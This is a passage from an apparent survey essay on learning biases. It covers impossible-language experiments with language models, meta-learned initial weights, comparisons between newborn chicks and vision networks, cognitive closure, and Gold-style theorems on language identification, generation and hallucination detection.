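Here c is a string of m − 1 symbols and y is the next symbol. For example, three coin tosses can be made into a string by writing each result twice. Heads, tails, tails becomes HHTTTT if the copies are side by side, or HTTHTT if the whole sequence is repeated. Each method produces a language of eight equally likely strings, which has 3 bits of uncertainty. A learner might have only the previous letter to predict from, with no information about position. The next letter matches the previous one 80% of the time in the first language, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and half the time in the second, which leaves 1 bit. The copies are just as predictable in the second language, but the learner has to use letters from further back.

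Someya and colleagues made 123 altered versions of an English corpus of about 5 million tokens and trained transformers and LSTMs on all of them. Local entropy, measured from the previous three tokens, accounted for about 92% of the variation in final error for both architectures. They found the same tendency in artificial languages generated from random automata with 16 to 32 states, so the result does not depend on shuffling English.

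Languages that are equally unpredictable can still have rules that differ in complexity. Many of the shuffles require a learner to discover a long list of arbitrary orders, and those shuffles also raise local entropy. The even–odd shuffle is a better answer to Bowers and Mitchell because its rule is about as short as the rule for reversal. In Someya and colleagues' corpus, local entropy was 2.92 for English, 2.98 for reversed English and 3.76 for the even–odd shuffle. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity on another corpus by 1.1%, while the even–odd shuffle raised it by 30.3%. The distance between related words can explain this difference, while the complexity of the rules alone cannot easily do so.

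This preference for local information would also explain why GPT-2 learns reversed sentences so easily. Reversing a sentence changes the direction of every relation between words but keeps neighbouring words together. The preference is therefore compatible with both GPT-2's difficulty with shuffles and its success on languages that linguists consider impossible.

### What mismatches with people can reveal

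Bowers and Mitchell were commenting on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. In another commentary on that article, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (December 2025), Kallini and Potts argued that mismatches between models and people are useful too. They propose a research cycle in which researchers train models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and state explicitly how those biases might relate to human ones. Researchers would then change the architecture to make the models match people more closely, and test it again. For example, transformers effectively have perfect memory for long stretches of text, and limiting this memory might strengthen their preference for local information. Kallini and Potts would also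 treat learning a language as a matter of degree.

In April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald replied to the commentaries with a similar argument in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* Like Kallini and Potts, they co-authored the 2024 experiments. They say Bowers and Mitchell miscounted, because every altered version in those experiments was harder than English. They also argue that a model can be informative without failing on all impossible languages, and that what matters is which biases its pattern of successes and failures reveals.

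Futrell and Mahowald distinguish hard constraints, which exclude some languages altogether, from soft ones, which make some languages easier than others. Much work in generative linguistics assumed hard constraints specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models suggests that soft constraints, including general ones such as a preference for local information, can explain much of what hard constraints were meant to explain. They accept that some soft constraints may be innate in humans and specific to language.

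The two sides disagree mainly about what the learning curves should be used for. Bowers and Mitchell want a model of human learning, so they consider a model poor if it easily learns a rule no human language uses. Futrell and Mahowald want to discover which biases help a learner acquire language, so their models can differ from people in many ways. Their approach still needs testable predictions, such as that languages with less local information are harder to learn. The claim that models have some biases that suit language is too weak to test.

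A preference for local information also leaves out much of what Chomsky meant by universal grammar. It does not directly determine whether rules refer to phrases. Kallini and Potts cite Hunter's 2025 argument that experiments should compare languages with and without phrase-based rules, and they welcome his proposed test cases. Among the languages tested so far, those with counted markers come closest to this comparison, but the results conflict. Kallini and colleagues found hardly any difference in perplexity, whereas Jia and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity rose by 8.1% when the rule counted tokens and by 32.9% when it counted words.

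### What people can learn

The argument against language models assumes that people cannot learn these languages. Nobody can test this directly, since raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. Researchers have instead taught artificial rules to people who already had a first language.

In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages and relatively impaired general abilities. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, explain that the researchers expected him to struggle with Epun's impossible rules if his talent came from a separate language faculty. According to Mitchell and Bowers, neither Christopher nor a group of ordinary adults mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. The ordinary adults eventually learned to express negation by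 reversing the subject and verb, but Christopher did not.

A brain-imaging study by Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, is more controversial. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented ones. One invented rule formed a question by reversing the word order of a statement, and another put negation after the third word. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region associated with grammar, correlated positively with performance on the real rules and negatively with performance on the invented ones.

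Researchers disagree about whether the participants learned the invented rules. The *Artificial grammar learning* page of the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences cites the study as evidence that people can learn a new language only if it follows natural principles. Futrell and Mahowald, however, report that participants learned the invented version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Mitchell and Bowers draw the opposite conclusion about language models, but they also report that participants mastered both kinds of rule, though participants responded faster with the natural ones.

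The study is therefore weak evidence that people cannot learn such rules. Adults may instead learn them in a different way, perhaps as puzzles, which would still differ from how language models learn them. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 used much the same internal mechanism for natural and counted markers, and Mitchell and Bowers found that their LSTMs used heavily overlapping weights for natural and unnatural sentences.

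### Slow learning and inability

A model may learn a language slowly but still learn it completely. Yang and colleagues found clear differences between real and altered languages early in training, but for French, Italian and Portuguese, many of these differences later shrank or stopped being significant. To distinguish slow learning from incomplete learning, researchers need to know the lowest error any learner could reach, which nobody knows exactly for English.

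McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, solved this problem with artificial languages of six symbols. Each language combines several streams made of three-symbol groups. In one stream, for example, the second symbol might always be one letter after the first, and the third two letters after the second, going back to a after f. Another stream might use steps of three and one. Two groups from each could give these streams:

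- Stream 1: a b d c d f
- Stream 2: b e f f c d

Joining the streams end to end gives the control language. Alternating between them gives a b b e d f c f d c f d, where the previous symbol carries no information about the next one because it comes from the other stream. With more streams, the distance to the nearest useful symbol grows. McInnerney and colleagues call a language k-antilocal if no run of up to k preceding symbols carries information about the next symbol.

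Only the first symbol of each group is random, with six equally likely values, so the lowest possible average error is (ln 6)/3, or about 0.6. Guessing gives an error of ln 6, or about 1.8. GPT-2 came within 1% of the minimum on every language, even when the previous eight symbols didn't help predict the next one. But it learned the interleaved languages more slowly than their controls, and the delay generally grew with distance.

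In these languages, missing local information delays GPT-2's learning but doesn't prevent it. DeBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, showed no delay. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's preference for local information may come from predicting text in order, though the two models also encode position differently.

These languages are far simpler than English, and GPT-2 had about 80 million training symbols for each. Someya and colleagues found differences in final error with much smaller corpora of natural text. The difference between slow learning and inability may matter little when data are limited. If a model needs three times as much text as is available to learn a language, it will fail to learn it, though more data could remove that limit. The small transformers that failed on eight-bit parity had a different problem, since they had already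 trained on every possible input. The experiments on reversible languages showed no failure like that, and GPT-2 even learned to tell its own length-based shuffle from others.

The experiments therefore contradict Chomsky's claim that models learn all these languages equally easily, at least for transformers and rules that separate related words. They do not show a hard limit on what the models can learn. The claim is close to correct for whole-sentence reversal in several experiments, and the results for counting are mixed.

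Larger models fit the claim better than GPT-2 does. Jia and colleagues trained several models on the same altered languages and measured how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even–odd shuffle | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
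| Reversal after a marker | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker after four words | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to a shift from grammar to meaning as models grow. But Llama and Qwen differed in more than size, because they had already trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before training on any altered sentences. A model that already handles English well may only need to learn how the new language rearranges it, much as the German adults already had a grammar when they encountered the invented rules. Testing whether size alone removes the preference for local information would require training models this large on the altered languages from random weights.

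## Networks given innate structure before training

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, whereas evolution may have prepared newborn animals for their environment. Researchers can prepare a network in a similar way by choosing its initial weights or adding structure to its design. If they keep the training data fixed, they can measure how much this preparation changes what the network learns.

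### How meta-learning finds a starting point

The standard way to choose initial weights is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It has two loops, one inside the other:

1. The procedure samples a task from a family of related tasks, with some training examples and some test examples.
2. In the inner loop, a copy of the network starts from the current initial weights and learns from the training examples by gradient descent.
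3. The procedure measures the copy's error on the test examples.
4. In the outer loop, it calculates how a small change in the initial weights would have changed that error, and adjusts them to reduce it.
5. It discards the copy and repeats these steps with new tasks, usually thousands of times.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and each task is to match a target number c, with an error of (w − c)². With a step size of ¼, one step of gradient descent moves w halfway to the target. If the sampled tasks have targets of 4 and 6, the outer loop converges to an initial weight of 5.

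| Initial weight | After one step towards 4 | After one step towards 6 | Average error on these tasks | Error after one step towards −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 56.25 |

An initial weight of 5 solves neither task, but training can easily solve either one from there. It is a worse starting point than 0 for a target of −10, which was not among the sampled tasks.

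### Four architectures with learned starting points

Bencomo and colleagues asked whether different architectures can hold the same bias equally well. They meta-trained 430 models, using LSTMs, transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs). An MLP connects each unit to every unit in the next layer, while a CNN applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

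The gaps between architectures almost disappeared in the concept-learning task, but not in a harder task with handwritten characters. In the harder task, a network saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then had to classify new examples of them, where guessing would score 5%.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all 30 training alphabets, one step | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets, one step |
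|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-training on all 30 alphabets reduced the transformer's deficit against the CNN from 62 points to 5. With only ancient alphabets, the deficit was 34 points. Five European alphabets worked almost as well as all 30, so the number of alphabets does not explain the difference. The CNN's built-in way of processing images seems to have made up for what the ancient alphabets lacked.

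Another task tested how well learned initial weights generalize. The network received noisy values of a function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, and had to predict the function's other values. After meta-training on odd divisors up to 40, the models did fairly well on even ones. With 20 examples, their mean squared error was between 0.9 and 2.5, compared with 5.3 to 35.4 for random initial weights after ten steps. But when meta-training used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed badly.

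The initial weights may not account for all of the gains, because the meta-learning also adjusted step sizes. In the one-weight example, training with a step size of ½ would reach any target from any starting weight.

A nativist can accept all of these results. The meta-trained networks learned quickly because they already contained knowledge from thousands of related tasks. The experiments show that innate knowledge could take the form of connection strengths, but not that it is unnecessary.

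### Transferring a preference for simple grammars

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023; journal version 2025) specified in advance what bias the network should acquire, which nobody had done in the handwriting task. They began with a Bayesian learner, a program that gives every hypothesis a prior probability and revises it as data arrive. Yang and Piantadosi had built one that could learn many formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, from ten or fewer examples. Its prior favours rules with short definitions.

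McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from a similar prior. In one, each string was an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. They meta-trained an LSTM on these languages and tested it on 56 others. It learned from almost as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner.

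The gain on English was smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the meta-trained network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the standard one. The difference was larger when data were scarce. With a small network and one thirty-second of the corpus, perplexity was 51.2 with meta-training and 57.4 without it. Meta-training also helped with sentences that pile up phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", a kind of repetition that the formal languages had included. On one broad grammar test, both networks scored about 73% when such sentences were left out.

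*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a prior, because a prior influences learning throughout, whereas initial weights only determine where the search begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each small set of examples after 6 to 15 rounds. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its training strings more closely and new strings less well.

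They also object that the original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which the network had seen in training. They tested longer strings in the language aⁿbⁿ, in which n a's are followed by n b's. After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, the network ended strings correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 training strings, it did so up to n = 45. The Bayesian learner found the exact rule, which works for every n. An LSTM with suitable weights can count exactly, so the limit is in learning those weights.

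The network still extended the pattern to more than twice the length it had seen, and Well and colleagues did not run a standard LSTM for comparison, so their results do not show that the transfer was useless. They suggest that the initial weights make a good approximation easy to learn but do not lead training to the exact rule. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) also calls McCoy and Griffiths' conclusion premature, and argues that meta-learning gives the network useful mechanisms instead of a prior.

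### Newborn chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they cannot do with a human infant. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier experiment by Wood, who hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one with a single virtual object that rotated through 60 degrees. The chicks could later recognise the object from 11 new viewpoint ranges.

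Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images from a moving viewpoint inside it, and trained CNNs on them without labels. They then added a simple classifier to tell the familiar object from an unfamiliar one. Accuracy on new viewpoints ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the learning method, compared with 50% for guessing.

Running the same test on untrained CNNs separated the effect of architecture from that of learning. A 10-layer CNN with random weights scored 60.1%, and a 34-layer one scored 76.1%, so the architecture alone accounted for much of the performance. With the best learning method, training added 28.8 points to the smaller network but only 4.2 to the larger one, so built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) found that an architecture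 made for images was not essential. Transformers also learned to recognise objects from the chicks' visual environment, although CNNs did 7.3% better.

Unlike the chicks, the networks had the help of a classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, in most tests from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The networks still beat chance when the classifier had labels for only one range. Artificial agents that had to learn and act for themselves did much worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), agents raised in virtual chambers fell far short of the chicks. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, all the chicks recognised their object against new backgrounds, and none of the artificial chicks did. A nativist could reasonably reply that the CNNs had learned useful features but not how to use them.

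### Learning from a child's head camera

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, gave their model a built-in method for using what the network learns. They trained a transformer on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network received one full frame and small patches covering a tenth of the next, and had to predict the rest of that frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches mainly add information about how things have moved.

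A fixed procedure finds an object by shifting one patch and checking which other parts of the predicted image move with it. Similar procedures estimate motion and depth, and none of them requires labelled examples. The system was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, and nearly perfect on most categories in a test of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them. Training on 132 hours of video from one child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network saw each clip only once and roughly in order of the child's age.

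Performance depended on the built-in structure. It fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames during training, and it also fell when they replaced the procedures with a simpler way of comparing the network's internal vectors. They describe the system as a form of "architectural nativism," meaning that the design and procedures are innate while the content comes from experience.

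Nativists might count more of this as innate knowledge. The procedure for finding objects assumes that the parts of an object move together, which is close to what some psychologists believe infants know from birth. The results challenge the view that infants need many innate concepts, but not the view that they need some innate principles about objects. The experiments also did not test whether the network predicts that hidden objects will persist, because it works with only two frames at a time.

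### Do video models expect objects to persist?

Psychologists test that expectation, called object permanence, by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test to a network called V-JEPA. V-JEPA's encoder turns video into vectors, and its predictor fills in the vectors for missing regions. The distance between the predicted and actual vectors is the measure of surprise.

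V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained versions, a model that predicted pixels, and two large language models that could process video all scored near chance. Even when trained on only 128 hours of unique video, V-JEPA scored over 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired knowledge of objects.

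The evidence has gaps. V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks at judging whether solid objects can pass through each other or what happens in collisions. Training also repeated the 128 hours of video about 2,000 times, so the network's total exposure was equivalent to 30 years of video.

Results were much worse on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with more realistic lighting and moving cameras. For *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. The model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours scored 54%, and a later version trained on over a million hours scored 52%, while people scored 96%. Since far more video hardly helped, the children's video was probably not the main reason for the low score.

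A correct choice between two videos may not depend on object permanence. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this on V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. They hid a moving ball and compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with the vectors for two versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without. In 92% of scenes, the prediction was at first closer to the version with the ball. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of the scenes, although the same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys. When they also hid most of the rest of the image, as in the model's original training, the model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds.

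Brief extra training could teach the model to expect hidden objects to persist. After 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball entered a box, its predictions always included the ball when the box opened, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But the score was a poor guide to object permanence in these models, because it also rose to 93.8% after training on scenes where nothing moved, and to 88.7% after training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

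Chicks provide the strongest evidence here that some knowledge is innate. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks without letting them see one object pass behind another. When a moving screen covered a chick's object and carried it to one side, seven of the eight spent more time near that screen. V-JEPA 2 failed at a similar task, predicting what is inside a moving box, until it received special training.

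In a second experiment, Wood and colleagues raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of such events, all four still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared. They might have gone to where they last saw it, though this would not explain the moving-screen result. Either way, they failed to learn a perfectly regular pattern, as we would expect if they had a strong bias.

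### The argument over built-in structure in AI

AI researchers also disagree about how much structure to build in. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods of search and learning eventually beat systems built on human knowledge, because they benefit more from growing computing power. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Marcus had argued in 2018 that even AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, relied on a built-in method for searching through possible moves. He wanted researchers to build in more, including ways to represent objects, places and causes.

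The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their behaviour to evolution and comparatively little to learning. He also pointed out that the human genome, which can hold about 6 billion bits, is too small to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for wiring a brain.

The vision experiments partly support both Sutton and Marcus. V-JEPA learned regularities about objects that nobody had programmed in, as Sutton would expect, but its successor scored barely above chance on IntPhys 2 after training on more than a million hours of video. Built-in structure helped when data were limited, as Marcus would expect, but the structure that helped in Aw and colleagues' work was a training task and a few short procedures, much less than Marcus's list of concepts. Aw and colleagues suggest that such structure is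 compatible with Sutton's position if search or evolution can discover it.

Zador's point is a problem for treating meta-learned weights as a model of innate knowledge. The LSTM that McCoy and Griffiths used has millions of individually set weights, and genes could not specify a brain's connections one by one. But they could specify a process that produces suitable connections before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal opens its eyes. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shapes, and the area of the image that affected each unit grew from layer to layer, much as it does in a CNN. Pandey and colleagues see this as support for learning over genetic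 instruction, though a nativist could answer that genes produce the waves.

### Can weights do the work of an architecture?

Initial weights cannot expand what an architecture can express. If no set of weights lets a one-layer transformer compute parity at every length, starting from better weights will not help. Within those limits, initial weights can provide much of the inductive bias that an architecture otherwise would, as the transformer's results on handwriting show. But the same bias may be easier to put into one architecture than another. McCoy and Griffiths found that their method for transferring a bias worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs.

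A bias set in the initial weights is easier to lose than one built into the architecture. Suppose an MLP starts with a copy of the same edge-detecting filter at every position in an image, so that it initially behaves like a CNN. If the training images contain edges only on the left, gradient descent will mainly adjust the copies there, and the network will no longer treat the two sides alike. A CNN has one shared filter, so whatever it learns on the left also applies on the right. Other architectural biases, such as the preference of ReLU networks for simple functions, also persist during training.

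A bias that is easy to change can be an advantage. The LSTM's bias came from formal languages with at most ten symbols, yet the network could still adapt to English. An expectation that resists later evidence, like that of the chicks, may need more protection from change. Wood and colleagues suggest that brains provide this protection through critical periods, after which some connections largely stop changing. Engineers can do the same by freezing some of a network's weights, but those weights then cannot adapt if the bias turns out to be wrong.

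## Proofs and arguments about detecting one's own errors

A learner whose bias can't change may never learn some things, but it might still detect that it has a limit, and perhaps where the limit lies. Philosophers have discussed this possibility for human minds, and computer scientists have proved related results about learning programs.

### Whether a limited mind could recognise its limits

Chomsky thinks the innate structure that lets people learn human languages also keeps them from learning other possible languages, and he expects the abilities behind science to have limits for the same reason. He calls questions that people can in principle answer "problems" and those they can't "mysteries". The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the general idea that the mind's inborn structure limits which questions people can answer, and therefore what they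 can know.

Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn argued that humans are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

McGinn thinks a mind can sometimes sense such a limit. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. This mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could not explain why the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature. But it could notice the regularity and be permanently puzzled by it. McGinn takes people's deep puzzlement about consciousness as a hint, though not proof, that they are in a similar position.

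Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that bafflement is a poor guide to the limits of what we can know, because having a true theory is different from finding it intuitive. This gives four possible situations, since we might do both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The available theory makes intuitive sense | Intuition fails |
|---|---|---|
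| A true theory is within reach | Ordinary successful science | Quantum mechanics |
| The true theory is out of reach | A false theory that people find convincing | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions but baffles even physicists, so being baffled by a theory doesn't always mean that something is wrong. A convincing false theory is a bigger problem for detecting limits, because nothing seems wrong.

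*On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) tries to answer a different objection, made by Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel. They argue that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. According to Kriegel, understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. Dennett adds that a library of all possible books must contain the best short explanation of consciousness, written in sentences that people can read. Demircioglu replies that some cognitive closure in animals has nothing to do with understanding questions, so the comparison with animals still supports the possibility of closure in humans.

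McGinn's argument also concerns a mind working largely with its own faculties. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that people extend their minds with instruments, writing, mathematics and other people. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, yet mathematicians can calculate how many edges it has. Boudry and colleagues expect science to slow down gradually rather than stop suddenly, and they want those who believe some problems are permanently beyond human understanding to show that no combination of tools would help.

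Dennett's library would also contain countless wrong explanations, many of them plausible, so being able to read the right one would not be enough to identify it.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that must identify the right language from a list of candidates that includes it. A language here is any set of strings, and numbers can stand in for strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes Gold's task as a game against an imagined adversary who makes the data as unhelpful as the rules allow.

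The adversary secretly chooses a language from a list that the learner knows. It then shows the learner only members of that language, one at a time. It may use any order and repeat members, but every member must appear eventually. The learner guesses the language after each example and is never told whether a guess was right. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

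Suppose the list contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. One strategy is to guess the smallest set that contains every number shown so far. If the language is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, this guess is right as soon as 5 appears. But if the language contains all the numbers, every guess is wrong. Always guessing "all numbers" is wrong if the language is finite, and no example from the language would contradict that guess.

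No cleverer strategy works for the whole list. Take any learner that identifies all the finite sets. The adversary can defeat it as follows:

1. Show 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail when the language really is {1}.
2. Show 2 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and every later number.

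Every positive whole number eventually appears, so the sequence validly presents the whole set. But the learner guesses a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

If the infinite set were not on the list, guessing the smallest set would always succeed. A learner that assumes the language is finite can therefore solve the task, but is guaranteed to fail if the language is infinite. Nativists use the theorem to argue that children must start with a restricted set of possible grammars.

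In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages can be learned. Each language L on the list must have a tell-tale, a finite set of L's members that is not contained in any other language on the list that lies entirely inside L. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the real language is a smaller one inside L.

In the example, the single number n is a tell-tale for {1, …, n}, because every set on the list that contains n also contains all the smaller numbers. The set of all positive whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite selection from it has a largest number m and is therefore contained in {1, …, m}. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) explains that learning is possible only if every language has a tell-tale and the learner has a way to find it.

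The regular languages fail this test. They include {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, as well as the set of all strings of a's, so the same argument applies.

A learner can eventually identify the right language from any finite list of candidates. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes Angluin's method for doing this, which puts smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them and always guesses the first that fits the examples so far. But the learner may not know when it has succeeded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a list with just two languages, all strings and all strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next one could have odd length.

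Letting a learner make more than one guess at a time helps only with some lists. For the sets of numbers above, a learner with two guesses could always name both the smallest set that fits and the infinite set. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives a list for which two guesses are not enough.

### Producing correct examples without knowing the rule

A language model has to produce new strings that belong to the language it has learned, but it doesn't have to name that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating such strings is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, where countable means that the languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The languages must be infinite because a generator would eventually run out of new strings in a finite one.

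A small change to the example shows how different identification and generation are. Suppose each set {1, …, n} is replaced with the set of all integers up to n, and the last language contains every integer. The adversary can still prevent identification, provided that it also works its way down through the negative numbers. But the learner can easily generate new members by subtracting 1 from the smallest number it has seen. Every language on the list that contains a number also contains all the integers below it, so the result is always new and correct.

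Other lists need a more careful method. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out, a generator that used the first candidate to fit the examples could get stuck on a language that contains the true one plus other strings, and no positive example would reveal the mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method considers only candidate languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. After n steps, it generates from the last such candidate among the first n on the list. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, and the examples eventually rule out all of them except those that contain it. From then on, the true language meets both conditions, and any later candidate that does so lies inside it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that any string from these later candidates therefore belongs to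 the true language.

The output may become less varied, because the later candidates can contain only a tiny part of the true language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei later found a method that covers at least half of that language in the long run. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary may use the other half as its examples.

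Generation can also take much less memory than identification. Flammarion and colleagues studied languages that a machine with at most s internal states can recognise. A learner whose memory grows polynomially with s can eventually produce a language that contains no errors and omits only strings of up to 2s − 2 symbols, which is 18 symbols for a ten-state machine. Identifying the language exactly takes exponentially more memory.

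A generator can therefore reach a point after which it makes no more mistakes, without being able to tell that it has done so.

### Why detecting hallucinations is as hard as identification

A hallucination is an output that sounds convincing but is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. In their version of the game, the secret language K contains all true statements, and each candidate on the list is one possible set of true statements. The set G contains everything the model can output. The detector sees the members of K one by one and can check whether any statement belongs to G or to any candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it correctly reports whether G contains anything outside K.

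Gold's adversary can defeat this detector too. Suppose the list again contains the sets {1, …, n} and the set of all positive whole numbers, and that the model can output any positive whole number. The model then hallucinates exactly when the true set is finite. The adversary shows 1 until the detector reports hallucinations, then 2 until it does so again, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the true set is infinite and the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly reports hallucinations infinitely often.

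Karbasi and colleagues proved that, for every countable list of languages, a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify every language on the list. They did this by showing how to convert either program into the other.

An identifier can be turned into a detector by running it on the examples and treating its current guess as the truth. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed ordering of all possible statements and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed language. The guess eventually becomes K and stays there, after which the detector makes no false reports. If G contains a false statement, the check reaches it after finitely many steps.

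The other direction uses the detector to test the candidates themselves:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard those that lack any of the examples shown so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, run the detector as if that candidate were the model's set of outputs.
3. Guess the first candidate that the detector clears.

Only finitely many candidates come before K. Some lack a member of K, and the examples rule each of these out when that member appears. The others contain K plus something false, so the detector eventually reports that they hallucinate. It also eventually reports that K does not. Once all of this has happened, the guess is always right.

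The theorem is about a single verdict on everything a model can output. Judging one fixed statement in the limit is easy, because a detector can label it false until it appears among the examples. But that detector would be useless in practice, since it would reject every true statement not yet among its examples.

Negative examples remove the obstacle, and Karbasi and colleagues proved that with them detection is possible for every countable list. In this setting, the adversary must eventually show every possible statement, labelled as true or false, so the detector only has to check whether the model can output any statement labelled false. If the true set is {1, 2, 3} and the model can also output 4, then 4 eventually arrives with the label "false" and the detector finds the error. A model that makes no errors never triggers the check.

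This method doesn't generalise from one error to another. It reports that the model is fine until it receives the label for an actual error. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

### Why confidence cannot check itself

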